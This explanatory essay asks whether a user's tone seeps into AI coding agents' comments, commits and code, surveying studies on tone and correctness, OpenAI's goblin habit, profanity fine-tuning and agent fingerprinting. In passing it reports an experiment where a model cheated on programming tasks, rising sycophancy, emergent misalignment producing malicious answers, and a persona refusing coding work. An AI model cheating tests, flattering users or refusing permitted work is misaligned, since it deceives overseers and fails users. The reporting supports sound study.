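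A record of the dispute can be calmly worded, but developers have written rules against such records and against milder references to the conversation. In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the system prompt of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which includes the instruction "*NEVER* talk to the user or describe your changes through comments." The developers of Google's programming language Dart keep a copy of another agent's prompt with their source code, and it contains the same sentence. A developer who publishes as jdevlieghere bans "Per the user's request" and "As discussed" because a comment outlives the conversation that led to it. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) has a category for excessive documentation in agents' patches, which includes comments that describe what changed instead of explaining why.

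People usually write such rules after something has annoyed them, so agents probably do write these comments. But the rules don't show that a user's hostility or humour causes the comments, since an agent could just as easily write "as discussed" after a pleasant conversation.

### The payment request in three tones

#### The hostile user

After a user writes "What the hell is wrong with you?", the agent may open the payment module, read the retry loop and run the tests before it writes a comment. A few hundred lines of code and output may then separate the insult from the comment, which probably reduces the insult's effect. In tests by Blevins and colleagues, models repeated proper nouns from the latest turn far more than those from earlier turns. If the same is true of swear words, an old insult affects the agent's writing less than the code it has just read.

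The commit message is riskier, because the agent has to say what the change was for, and the best description of the fault is in the user's request, right beside the abuse. The agent still seems unlikely to write "fuck" there, because developers train models to keep work text professional. It is more likely to answer the accusation with a message like "Properly fix retries, now fully verified". "Properly" and "fully" give a maintainer no information, and make sense only as a defence against "try not to fuck it up". All of this is inference from studies of chat and from how models are trained.

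#### The joking user

"Buy one, pay twice" is a short, accurate and memorable name for the bug, so an agent could reuse it, as a colleague would, and write a test called `test_no_buy_one_pay_twice`. Copying is the main risk here because the phrase carries technical information. The instruction-tuned models' tendency to repeat names also suggests that an agent might copy the phrase, though a company's name is different from a joke.

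The user's other joke, "Accounting would like its weekend back", contains no information about the code, so the agent has no technical reason to repeat it. It could still appear as "Give accounting its weekend back" in a pull request, where a cheerful opening line is more common. An agent might also make up a new joke in the same spirit, which a search for the user's words would miss.

#### The role-playing user

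Since "talk like one" sets no limit, the agent has to decide what the instruction covers. An agent that treats the pirate as its identity for the day has reason to write everything as a pirate, including code comments.

Models differ widely in how fully they adopt a character. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve coding tasks under four system prompts. One was neutral, two were biographies of engineers, and the fourth described a research librarian named Linnea. Linnea's biography didn't mention code or turning down work, but Opus brought up being a librarian, or not being a programmer, in 55 of 60 replies, and in 12 it wrote no code. GPT-5.5 did neither in its 59 complete replies.

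So a model can extend a character well beyond what its instructions mention. Opus also wrote as if it were the engineers, with phrases such as "in my experience". But Salomon and colleagues decided what to count only after seeing the replies, and they tested only one character who wasn't an engineer. They also put the character in the system prompt, while the shop's user gives it in an ordinary message. And they searched whole replies without separating comments from the surrounding chat. They have published all 480 replies, so someone could check the comments separately.

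Users can also add a character to the system prompt themselves. *Output styles*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, describes a setting that adds a role and tone to the system prompt. Users who write a custom style can choose whether to keep the built-in software engineering instructions. A pirate persona added this way would be in the context for every edit, and removing the built-in instructions would leave less text to counter it.

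### Does it carry over from chat to files?

No published experiment seems to have given the same agent the same task in a neutral and a non-neutral style, then compared the register of the files it writes. Searches turn up similar studies, but they measure something else.

*Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (2025) rewrote coding prompts to sound excited or anxious while keeping their meaning. It studies how stable the models' output is under such changes, not how the comments sound. *Code Roulette* (2025) wrote prompts in the manner of four people: a junior software engineer, a principal engineer, an English teacher and an astrophysicist. Only the two engineers' prompts for a bicycle database produced a user table with a password field. The teacher's request for financial reports produced instructions for submitting the reports, and no code. These differences are in content, and they arose partly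 because the four prompts asked for different things.

The closest evidence about text inside code concerns the language of the prompt. In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) translated 460 Python and Java tasks from English into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. They gave the tasks to GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 and recorded which language the models used in identifiers, comments and text strings.

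Identifiers were almost always in English, but the language of comments varied. In Python, after Spanish prompts, Claude wrote comments in Spanish slightly more often than in English (15.1% of cases against 13.8%). After Hindi prompts, its English comments outnumbered its Hindi ones by more than thirty to one. Text strings matched the prompt's language less often than comments did. After Spanish prompts, Claude wrote them in Spanish in 2.8% of cases and in English in 16.1%.

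A second experiment suggests that the identifiers stayed the same because the names already in the code had a stronger effect than the request. The researchers took 100 Python tasks and translated the function's signature, the line that gives its name and inputs, into Italian. DeepSeek's identifiers were then wholly Italian in 92% of cases. When the signature stayed in English and the instructions asked for Italian, the figure was 18%. For GPT-4o mini, the two figures were 88% and 29%.

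If tone behaves like language, a user's style should affect comments more readily than names, and surrounding code should limit the effect. That assumption is very uncertain, because someone who writes in Spanish may well want Spanish comments, but hardly anyone who swears at an agent wants swearing in the code. The models also answered single requests, without the reading and testing that an agent does before it edits a file.

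#### Reasons to expect less leakage

Code has strong conventions, and models have been trained on a lot of it. *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (2026) found that generated code followed common coding rules whether the prompt was in English, Japanese or Chinese. For each prompt language, Pylint, a program that checks Python code, gave about 0.2 warnings per line of GPT-4o's code. Afrin and colleagues found more formatting warnings after non-English prompts, but mostly for minor issues such as long lines. Pylint doesn't check tone, so both results show only that the form of code changes little when the prompt changes.

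An agent also reads much more of the project than of the user's chat, including text close to the line it is about to edit. *From Correctness to Collaboration* found that developers often tell agents to follow local style. Existing files can influence an agent even when the user asks for a different style. A developer who blogs as atomic14 (2026) asked Claude to write in ASD-STE100, a simplified form of English for technical documents, but it kept to what it called the "house convention". He then realised that the cause was his own repository, where more than 700 earlier commits contained documents and notes in the old style. This is a single anecdote, but if existing files can outweigh a style that the user explicitly asks for, they should usually outweigh one that the user merely uses in chat.

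#### Reasons to expect more

These protections are weakest in free-form text. READMEs have no fixed grammar and often use "you" for the reader, as chat replies do. Pull request descriptions are even closer to conversation, because the agent is explaining its work to somebody, usually just after explaining it to the user. Both chat studies concern conversational text, so their findings should apply better to pull request descriptions than to variable names.

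A new project lacks the other protection, existing files for the agent to match. If the role-playing user asks for a payment module and a README in an empty folder, the user's message may be the only prose in the context apart from the agent's standing instructions. The code would probably still look ordinary, since an idempotency key works the same way whatever role the user is playing, but the agent could easily open the README with "Welcome aboard".

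## Whether the user's tone changes the code itself

In the payment example, the clean comment and the one with swearing sat above the same line of code, so the shop would charge its customers once either way. But the user's tone might also change the code itself. An agent that has been threatened might rush the fix and leave the double charge in place.

Several studies have tested whether a user's tone affects the code. Most find a small effect or none, and their results differ on which tones do harm. The technical information in a request matters considerably more than its tone.

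### Sarcasm, politeness and threats

Jagannathan and Mirchandani (2026), in *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior*, address the question most directly. Their study, which Google Research lists among its publications, compared neutral, polite, rude, sarcastic and threatening prompts on coding models including Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5 and CodeGemma. Neutral prompts had the best average correctness, 5.88 on a scale of 1 to 10. The abstract gives the other results as percentage changes. If these are relative to the neutral scores, they work out as follows:

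| Tone | Average correctness | Fall from neutral | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.88 | | |
| Threatening | 5.79 | 0.09 points (1.5%) | Defensiveness up 52.9% |
| Polite | 5.60 | 0.28 points (4.7%) | Sycophancy up 36.4% |
| Sarcastic | 5.35 | 0.53 points (9.0%) | Sycophancy up 82.5% |

The abstract has no separate figure for rude prompts. It also gives no starting level for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or defensiveness, so the large percentages are hard to interpret. On a ten-point scale, an 82.5% rise could take a score from 1.2 to 2.2 or from 4 to 7.3.

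The differences in correctness are small, and the abstract doesn't give the sample size or margins of error needed to tell whether they exceed chance. If scores for individual answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is a guess, the fall for sarcasm would exceed the usual 95% margin of error with about 170 graded answers per tone. The fall for politeness would need about 630, and the fall for threats about 6,200. These rough numbers would be lower if the study used the same tasks for every tone, but it could still be large enough to confirm the sarcasm result and far too small to show whether threats affect correctness.

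The abstract doesn't describe the tasks or the graders either. Tests usually give a pass or a fail, so a score out of ten suggests that a person or a judge model (a language model that scores text against a written rubric) graded the code. If the grader saw the prompts, the tone of the prompts could have affected the scores. It is also unclear whether all five versions of a request contained the same technical information. Jagannathan and Mirchandani's advice to use neutral, professional prompts is harmless, but the abstract alone can't establish that sarcasm makes code worse.

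### Threats, with tests as the grader

In the peer-reviewed study *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) avoided the grading problem by running the code. They put a short opening before each programming task and left the task itself unchanged. They based the openings on a questionnaire about how people influence one another at work, for example through flattery, personal favours or official policy. The "pressure" opening begins "I am not asking you; you must complete this task" and includes a warning of "very negative consequences". The neutral one is a plain request for a solution.

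Five open-weight models produced a total of about 180,000 answers. The problems were 1,055 self-contained puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 485 real bugs in open-source projects from SWE-bench Verified.

On the puzzles, pressure and a second version of the threat both lowered correctness and led to more warnings from a program that looks for security flaws. The effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations for correctness. Code written under pressure also had a smaller share of comments. On the real bugs, the opening had no significant effect on correctness, security warnings or comments, although pressure did produce longer code.

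The lack of an effect on real bugs is only weak evidence that threats are harmless there. Results on those tasks varied much more between runs, and even the best model produced valid Python only 57% of the time, so a small effect would have been hard to detect. The models also had to write each fix in one attempt, whereas a coding agent can run the tests and correct its mistakes, which might remove some of the harm.

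Deaconu and colleagues publish one pair of answers from Llama 3.1, a small model. The puzzle asks for the fewest characters left over when a string is split into dictionary words. After the neutral opening, the model wrote a correct solution with a full description and several comments. After the threat, it wrote a wrong solution that counted every character after the last point it could reach using whole words. The only comment in that solution, "Find the maximum index where dp[i] is True", is neutral in tone.

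Threats did the least damage in Jagannathan and Mirchandani's results and the most in Deaconu and colleagues' results. The studies used different models and ways of grading, so both could be right, but neither supports a general rule. Deaconu and colleagues also kept their prompts semi-formal, so their threats contain no swearing or insults. A user who swears without threatening anyone might have no such effect.

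### Angry messages contain different information

The shop's three users all sent the same technical sentences. Real users who are angry may leave something out or add something useful. Here are two invented messages about the same bug:

> Customers are getting charged twice AGAIN. Fix your damn retry code.

> Still broken, you useless thing. Order 1042 was charged at 14:02:07 and again at 14:02:09, with two different keys.

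The first message leaves out the limit of three attempts, so an agent could stop the double charges by removing retries and then fail a test that expects three attempts. The second is at least as rude, but the two different keys in it almost identify the cause. It would probably get a better fix than a polite "Payments seem a bit off, could you take a look?" A study that compared angry and calm messages without checking their content could find that anger hurts or helps, depending on which kind of angry message was more common.

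In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) took issue reports from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro and sorted their contents into categories, such as the problem, the steps to reproduce it and the desired behaviour. They then had a model rewrite the reports in the casual style of real requests from SWE-chat, keeping technical details such as error messages and file paths. This let them change the style alone, or remove one kind of information without changing the style.

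The comparison covered four models, two from the DeepSeek V4 family and two from MiMo V2.5, each working as an agent. When all the information was kept, the casual style made no difference to bug fixes on average and lowered success on feature requests by 1.8 percentage points. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant. Leaving out the description of the desired behaviour had a much larger effect, lowering the share of bugs fixed from about 54% to 46%, a drop that was significant for all four models.

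Reproduction steps and details of the user's system made no measurable difference on average, although Kim and colleagues note that some bugs may require them. An angry user who writes "charge them once, and give up after three tries, damn it" may therefore help an agent more than a polite user who lists their software versions. This is an inference, because the study compared casual with formal writing and didn't test hostility. It also left out the strongest models available at the time.

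Longer sessions make it even harder to isolate tone. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) compared a neutral simulated user with a demanding one called the Expert Nitpicker. With the Nitpicker, success rates fell for four of the five models, including from 29.3% to 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. But those four models also had nearly twice as many exchanges with the user, so the conversations differed in length as well as in the user's manner. The falls may also be partly due to chance. All the percentages are consistent with a set of 75 tasks, in which case Opus's fall would be a difference of five tasks.

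### Rudeness and requests for short answers

The popular claim that rudeness improves answers comes largely from *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025). They asked GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, and it got 84.8% right when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a difference of two questions. The follow-up, also called *Mind Your Tone* (2026), found that the effect varied between models, with no consistent direction. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reported average accuracy over ten runs of 88.7% for polite prompts, 89.0% for rude ones and 88.7% for threatening ones. But answers to rude prompts were about 12% shorter than answers to polite ones.

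In October, Bennett (2026), in *Does Being Rude to AI Work?*, sent polite, neutral and hostile prompts to six models to test whether rudeness saves money by making answers shorter. Much of the apparent saving disappeared when he separated rudeness from instructions to keep the answer short. Bennett was writing for Arize AI, which sells software for testing AI systems and so has an interest in persuading developers to run such tests. The result is still plausible, because "just give me the damn code" is both rude and a request to leave out the explanation.

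A smaller experiment shows how easily tone gets mixed up with instructions. *Does it matter if you're polite to Claude?*, a Substack article, describes 500 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, covering five coding and research tasks in seven tones. Its "rude" prompt reads "Just do this. No explanations, no disclaimers, no fluff." The article reports that rude and urgent prompts shortened answers by 25% to 30%, but any model that followed that instruction would write less, whatever the tone.

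The "hostile" prompt is a better test of tone because it doesn't ask for brevity. It tells the model that its last answer was useless and orders it not to "screw it up". Compared with neutral prompts, it made Sonnet's answers 17% shorter and Opus's 30% longer. Even this prompt adds some false information, since there was no previous answer.

All 500 answers were correct, so tone caused no errors on these easy tasks, but this doesn't show whether it would on harder ones. On the one task that asked for a plan before the code, Sonnet's plans shrank from 0.78 to 0.55 times the length of the code when the prompt was hostile. Opus's shrank most under flattery, from 0.60 to 0.42. Less planning could plausibly hurt on a difficult bug, but each ratio comes from at most about ten answers if the requests were spread evenly over the tasks.

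The same article describes an Anthropic experiment that suggests how tone could affect code. Researchers found a pattern of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that they associated with desperation. When they artificially strengthened it, the model took shortcuts and tried to cheat on programming tasks. An insult might also activate such a pattern, but probably much less strongly than direct adjustment can.

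### Swearing inside the reasoning

Users' swearing might also matter if it led a model to swear in its private reasoning and that changed the answer. *F-bombs don't make LLMs smarter* (Zoltan, 2026) tested whether swearing in the reasoning changes the answer. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, Zoltan inserted a word, such as "Wait" or a swear word, and made it continue, up to twice per question. Earlier research had found that "Wait" works well for this, apparently because it prompts the model to check its work.

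| Inserted word | AIME24 (competition maths) | MATH500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no extra reasoning | 50.0% | 92.4% | 57.1% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Oh" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 57.1% |
| "Fuck" | 50.0% | 92.4% | 58.6% |
| "Shit" | 46.7% | 92.4% | 56.1% |

"Fuck" did about as well as "Oh". "Shit" did slightly worse on two tests, but on one of them, AIME24, the difference was a single problem out of 30. The experiment did not involve coding or a user who swears. It also doesn't show why some models swear when they are stuck, because Zoltan chose the words himself. The results suggest that a swear word in the reasoning has little effect by itself on the answer.

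### Why correctness scores can't detect leakage

The evidence on current coding agents is too limited to rule out an effect of tone on correctness. The peer-reviewed experiment by Deaconu and colleagues used older open-weight models, and the tests of newer ones are small, lack detail or changed more than the prompt's tone. A developer who wants a correct fix should state the desired behaviour and avoid threats. There is little reason to think a joke or a swear word will break the code.

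Correctness scores don't measure leakage, because tests don't check comments. A model could pass every test in every tone and still write rude comments. Llama's answer to the string puzzle was wrong, but its comments were impeccably professional.

Some of these studies measured comments or style, but not in a way that settles the question. Deaconu and colleagues counted comments and rated the quality of some, but a tidy file with fewer comments may contain no leaked style. They also labelled the tone of a sample of answers, but each label covered the whole answer, including any explanation around the code. Jagannathan and Mirchandani's abstract reports sycophancy scores but doesn't separate what a model told the user from what it wrote in the code.

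The Substack experiment comes closest to showing such an effect. Its author reports that hostile prompts led both models to write more "defensive docstrings" (a docstring is the description at the top of a function), although neither model ever apologized. These docstrings could reflect the user's tone if they contain emphatic claims that the code is correct. They could also reflect ordinary caution, such as a note about what happens when the input is empty, which a maintainer would welcome. The author quotes none of them, so telling the two apart would require comparing them with the docstrings the same models wrote for the neutral prompt.

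## Style that comes from the model's training

Part of a model's style is in place before any user types a word, so an odd phrase in a file doesn't show that the user caused it. Suppose the joking user's agent fixes the payment bug and writes the comment "One key per charge keeps the double-billing goblin away". The comment looks like leakage because the user has been joking all morning, but the user never mentioned goblins, and in 2026 OpenAI found that its coding agent, Codex, tended to mention them.

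Two kinds of training matter for style. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system called a reward rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, some of which earlier models may have written.

### How Codex got its goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users first complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

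The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in Nerdy, a personality ChatGPT offered at the time. Its system prompt included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

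The prompt explains some of the playfulness, but the passages OpenAI quotes from it don't mention goblins. To find out why the model had settled on them, OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks from reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. (This is a share of datasets. It doesn't show how large the preference was.)

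OpenAI applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. This is consistent with the heavy concentration in Nerdy answers. If goblin mentions doubled from 100 to 200 per 10,000 Nerdy answers and from 1 to 2 per 10,000 other answers, the habit would have spread, but Nerdy answers would still account for most of the mentions.

OpenAI thinks the model's habit of mentioning goblins spread partly because its own answers were reused in training. Rewarded answers mentioned goblins, some of the model's answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training made such mentions more likely again. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also mentioned frogs, but most of those uses were legitimate.

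A habit from a chat personality could reach a coding agent because the two shared a model. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Romain Huet as saying that the company merged Codex and its main model into a single system with GPT-5.4. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

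OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt, where it appears twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. The instruction forbids talk of the listed creatures and any other animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", so Codex could still mention the goose in the game about a goose that runs a bank. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban.

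OpenAI's explanation is convincing but not conclusive. The company doesn't report retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would test the explanation directly, and some other change in training could have raised mentions both with and without the prompt. OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. The case still shows that a user's settings can't fully control a model's style. OpenAI says a chosen personality should not affect requested code, but that helps little once training has made the personality's habits part of the model.

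### Did the goblins reach any files?

OpenAI's account describes metaphors in answers. It says nothing about comments or variable names.

In *The Goblin Incident*, Vaughan (2026) writes that a Google engineer, Barron Roth, saw Codex put "goblin" into code comments and variable names, and cites Gizmodo for it. But the Gizmodo article reports that Roth searched his chat logs with agents running on GPT-5.5 in a different program, Openclaw, and found "goblin" in messages to the user. Gizmodo's writer thought the model was using it as a word like "thingy", while Vaughan describes it as a substitute for "thingy" in code comments.

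Vaughan may still be right, since a model that calls things goblins in chat could easily do so in a code comment. But he doesn't show a file where this happened, and nobody else seems to have confirmed it. For now, the goblin case is evidence about what models write to users, and any effect on files is an inference.

A quick check can also miss a habit like this. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an attempt in April 2026, lasting about an hour, to get five GPT models to mention goblins in reply to single questions. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 answers without a system prompt and in none with the Codex prompt. *Goblin Mode* treats these results as evidence against a cause in training, but OpenAI's account points to one.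 One-word answers leave no room for a metaphor, so a test for stylistic habits needs longer writing of the kind the agent normally produces.

### How far a trained style spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the spread of the goblins on a small scale in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to adopt a behaviour under one fixed system prompt, then tested them under other prompts. One of the four behaviours was putting "goblin" in every answer. Two models, four behaviours and 15 training prompts for each behaviour gave 120 trained models.

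The score for how narrowly a behaviour stayed with its prompt was its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts, so a low score means the behaviour spread to the other prompts. For example, a model that said "goblin" in 90% of answers under its training prompt and 30% under the others would score 60 points.

The goblin habit spread widely when a model learned it under "You are a helpful assistant", but under some other prompts it mostly stayed confined to the prompt used in training. The researchers think this depends on how close a prompt keeps the model to its default persona, the helpful assistant it plays unless told otherwise. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default. Prompts that moved it further tended to keep the habit narrower, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for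 Llama.

Earlier training matters too. When the researchers trained a model to say "goblin" with no system prompt and then trained it again under another prompt, the score fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first round had already taught the model to say "goblin" by default. But the score also fell when the two rounds taught different behaviours, which is harder to explain that way.

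Zhao and colleagues' findings fit OpenAI's suspicion about recycled answers, although OpenAI's models are far larger and their goblin habit began with a reward rather than supervised fine-tuning. Once a habit is in the general training data, it no longer depends on the setting in which it began.

#### Training a model to swear

Training a model on a style can change more than its vocabulary. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, an informal experiment from 2025, tested whether training Llama 3.1 8B on swearing alone would cause emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes harmful in unrelated conversations.

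The training data began as ordinary answers about topics from Wikipedia. One model rewrote them to include frequent swearing while keeping the facts, and two models then removed any that had become hostile or inaccurate, leaving about 2,000. The experimenter trained one copy of Llama on these answers and another on the originals, then asked both copies the questions from the original research on emergent misalignment.

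The experimenter's main conclusion was that the swearing copy's answers all suited the type of person who swears a lot. When told "hey I feel bored", the copy insulted the user and then offered to help. When granted a wish, it was sometimes selfish. Its answers were often less coherent, but they were seldom malicious. Among the 75 answers that an automatic grader rated worst, the experimenter judged 10 clearly malicious and 2 selfish without malice, while the copy trained on clean answers produced no malicious ones. The grader had marked down many harmless answers for their tone, even after the experimenter told it that profanity was acceptable.

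This was one person's project on one small model, and larger studies of emergent misalignment have since produced more complicated results. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open-weight models before and after harmful training. The training strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, along with others for deception, manipulation and characters that ignore safety rules, so a model's tone can change along with its behavior. They also found that training on human-written documents with related content did not reliably make models harmful, while training on question-and-answer pairs made from the same documents did, so the form of the training text evidently matters as well as its subject.

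*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied a single model, Qwen2.5-14B, in which four unrelated kinds of bad advice drew on a common pattern of internal activity. The results suggest that style is the smaller part of that pattern, since 82% of it lay outside the pattern the researchers had extracted for style. Blocking the common pattern during training cut harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

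These experiments changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. None of them involved a user who swears, and a user's anger during a coding session doesn't change the weights. The experiments are relevant because an agent might start a session with several traits it picked up together in training. If a commit message is both crude and contemptuous of the previous programmer, both traits could have come from the same training.

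### Swearing without an angry user

Two Vals AI studies from November 2026 examine models that swear while working on benchmark tasks, where an angry user is an unlikely cause. *Inkling 2 Small* covers 2,655 runs of one model on 13 benchmarks. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* extends the search to 200,353 runs by 102 models on 21 benchmarks.

Both use the same counting rules. "Fuck" includes variants such as "fucking", but excludes the programming languages brainfuck and boolfuck, a gene named FucK, and censored spellings. Excluding censored spellings visibly affects the counts, since in one run Inkling 2 Small wrote "F*CK" 787 times and the full word five times. The other swear words counted are "shit", "bullshit", "bitch", "bastard", "pissed", "goddamn", "asshole", "dickhead", "wtf", "omfg" and "FFS" as an exclamation. These count only as whole words,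 and not in code or names, so a typeface called Bastarda and the text encoding WTF-8 are excluded. One "wtf" in a test string was counted anyway.

The list leaves out "damn", "hell" and "crap", so the hostile user's "What the hell is wrong with you?" does not count as swearing.

Of the 102 models, 14 swore at least once:

| Model | Runs with any swear word | Runs with "fuck" |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 8.2% | 27 |
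| Inkling 2 Small | 4.8% | 50 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 4.5% | 1 |
| Ember-1 | 1.8% | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.4% | 1 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.3% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 0.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.2% | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.2% | 0 |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 0.1% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 0.06% | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.05% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 0.04% | 0 |

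How often a model swears depends heavily on its tasks. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 133 of its 198 runs (67%) on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its executable and a description. It swore in about 4.4% of its other runs.

Comparisons on the same benchmark are better evidence that the model matters. On Terminal-Bench 4, 19 of 198 runs by MiMo V2.6 Pro contained swearing, compared with none of 198 for its predecessor, V2.5 Pro. Ember-1 is a version of Kimi K3 that another company, Fireworks, trained to reason more briefly. The share of runs with swearing was nearly four times as high for Ember-1 as for Kimi K3.

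All 14 models came out on or after 16 July 2026. Vals AI had a reasonable amount of reasoning text from 21 older models, and none of them swore in 38,080 runs. But the newer models wrote far more, so they had more opportunities to swear. TechSpot also mentions an earlier case, a bug report from December 2025 in which Claude responded to a broken coding challenge with "fuck this. I've done everything I can." Connor Frank, who wrote both studies, told The Economist his working theory is that models may now swear because laboratories train them on harder tasks, where they get stuck more often and use the frustrated language in their training data.

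#### Does swearing predict failure?

In the larger study, models other than Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" in 36 runs. Of the 33 that were graded, 29 failed. TechSpot reports that runs with profanity succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs, and claims in its headline that swearing "usually means they're failing". Four successes in 33 is also 12%, so TechSpot's figure may describe only this small group.

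The comparison with all runs is misleading because most of the swearing comes from certain models and hard tasks. For example, Inkling 2 Small failed 46 of the 48 graded runs in which it wrote "fuck", but it also failed about 75% of all its graded runs, and 96% of those failures didn't contain the word. Vals AI concludes in the first study that swearing doesn't predict failure.

A difficult task can cause both the swearing and the failure. So can a long run, which gives the model more chances to swear and is often long because the model is stuck. Inkling 2 Small never wrote "fuck" in a run of under 100 steps, but did in 29 of the 370 runs of 500 steps or more. It also swore most on the benchmarks with the longest runs, so Vals AI can't separate the effect of length from that of the task. MiMo V2.6 Pro usually wrote "fuck" just after a check had failed, which also suggests that the swearing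 didn't cause the trouble.

#### Were the files clean?

Vals AI can't say whether models swear in code comments or commit messages, because it read the models' reasoning and messages but not their tool calls, where that text would be. No model wrote "fuck" in a message in any of the 33 graded runs, which suggests that models keep their swearing away from readers. They may do the same in files, but someone would have to search the files to find out.

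### Habits in pull requests and commits

Better evidence about artifacts comes from attempts to identify agents by how they write. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied 33,580 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It trained a classifier to identify the agent from 41 features of each pull request, such as the length of its commit messages, the number of bullet points, the density of comments and the hour of submission.

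The classifier scored 97.2% on F1, a measure that combines how often its labels are right with how many of each agent's pull requests it identifies. This average is weighted by the number of pull requests, 65% of which came from Codex. With all five agents weighted equally, it is about 89%. The classifier identified only 57% of Claude Code's 458 pull requests.

Some agents sign their work with a line such as "Generated with Claude Code", so a classifier could be relying on these signatures. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), a follow-up from August, removed the signatures, links and tool names. A new classifier that used only the text of pull requests and commits still had a weighted F1 of 0.947, compared with 0.973 when nothing was removed. The score for Claude Code fell much more, from 0.717 to 0.446.

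The follow-up also shows that agents differ far more in how they describe a change than in the code they write. On a more balanced sample, the text of pull requests and commits gave a score of 0.890, while the code gave 0.589. A user's style would also have the most room to show in the descriptions.

In his second study, in August, Ghaleb measured the direction of each difference and found that Codex is brief in everything, with a median commit message of 35 characters. This reverses part of his first study, in January, where he wrote that Codex stood out for its detailed, multi-line commit messages because multi-line messages were the feature that did most to identify it. A feature can also identify an agent by being absent. Signatures had also distorted the count of multi-line messages, since adding one turns a one-line message into a multi-line one.

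Telling agents from people is harder. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories and hid the signatures. Given one agent commit and one human commit, their best detector would rank the agent's higher about 86% of the time. That sounds good until one remembers that agents had signed only 5.9% of the commits in the test. At that rate, at most 33% of the commits it flagged were known to be an agent's. (Some of the rest may have been too, because "human" here means only that nobody left a recognised signature.)

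Message length and the size of the change provided most of the signal. In a typical repository, the median commit message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. So a long, emphatic commit message on the payment fix may just reflect the agent's usual length rather than a defensive reaction to the hostile user.

These fingerprints identify whole products, and training is only one possible source of them. Copilot begins 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", which looks more like a built-in template than a habit of the model. Horikawa and colleagues found that Copilot became much harder to detect within ten months as fewer of its commits carried a standard merge template. Some fingerprints may also arise because people choose different agents for different work.

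#### How reviewers respond

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compares the same five agents' descriptions of 33,596 pull requests on 11 features, including the density of emojis and of polite phrases such as "please", "sorry" and "let me know". It also analyses 28,961 reviewer comments, using a model to classify the tone of the English ones.

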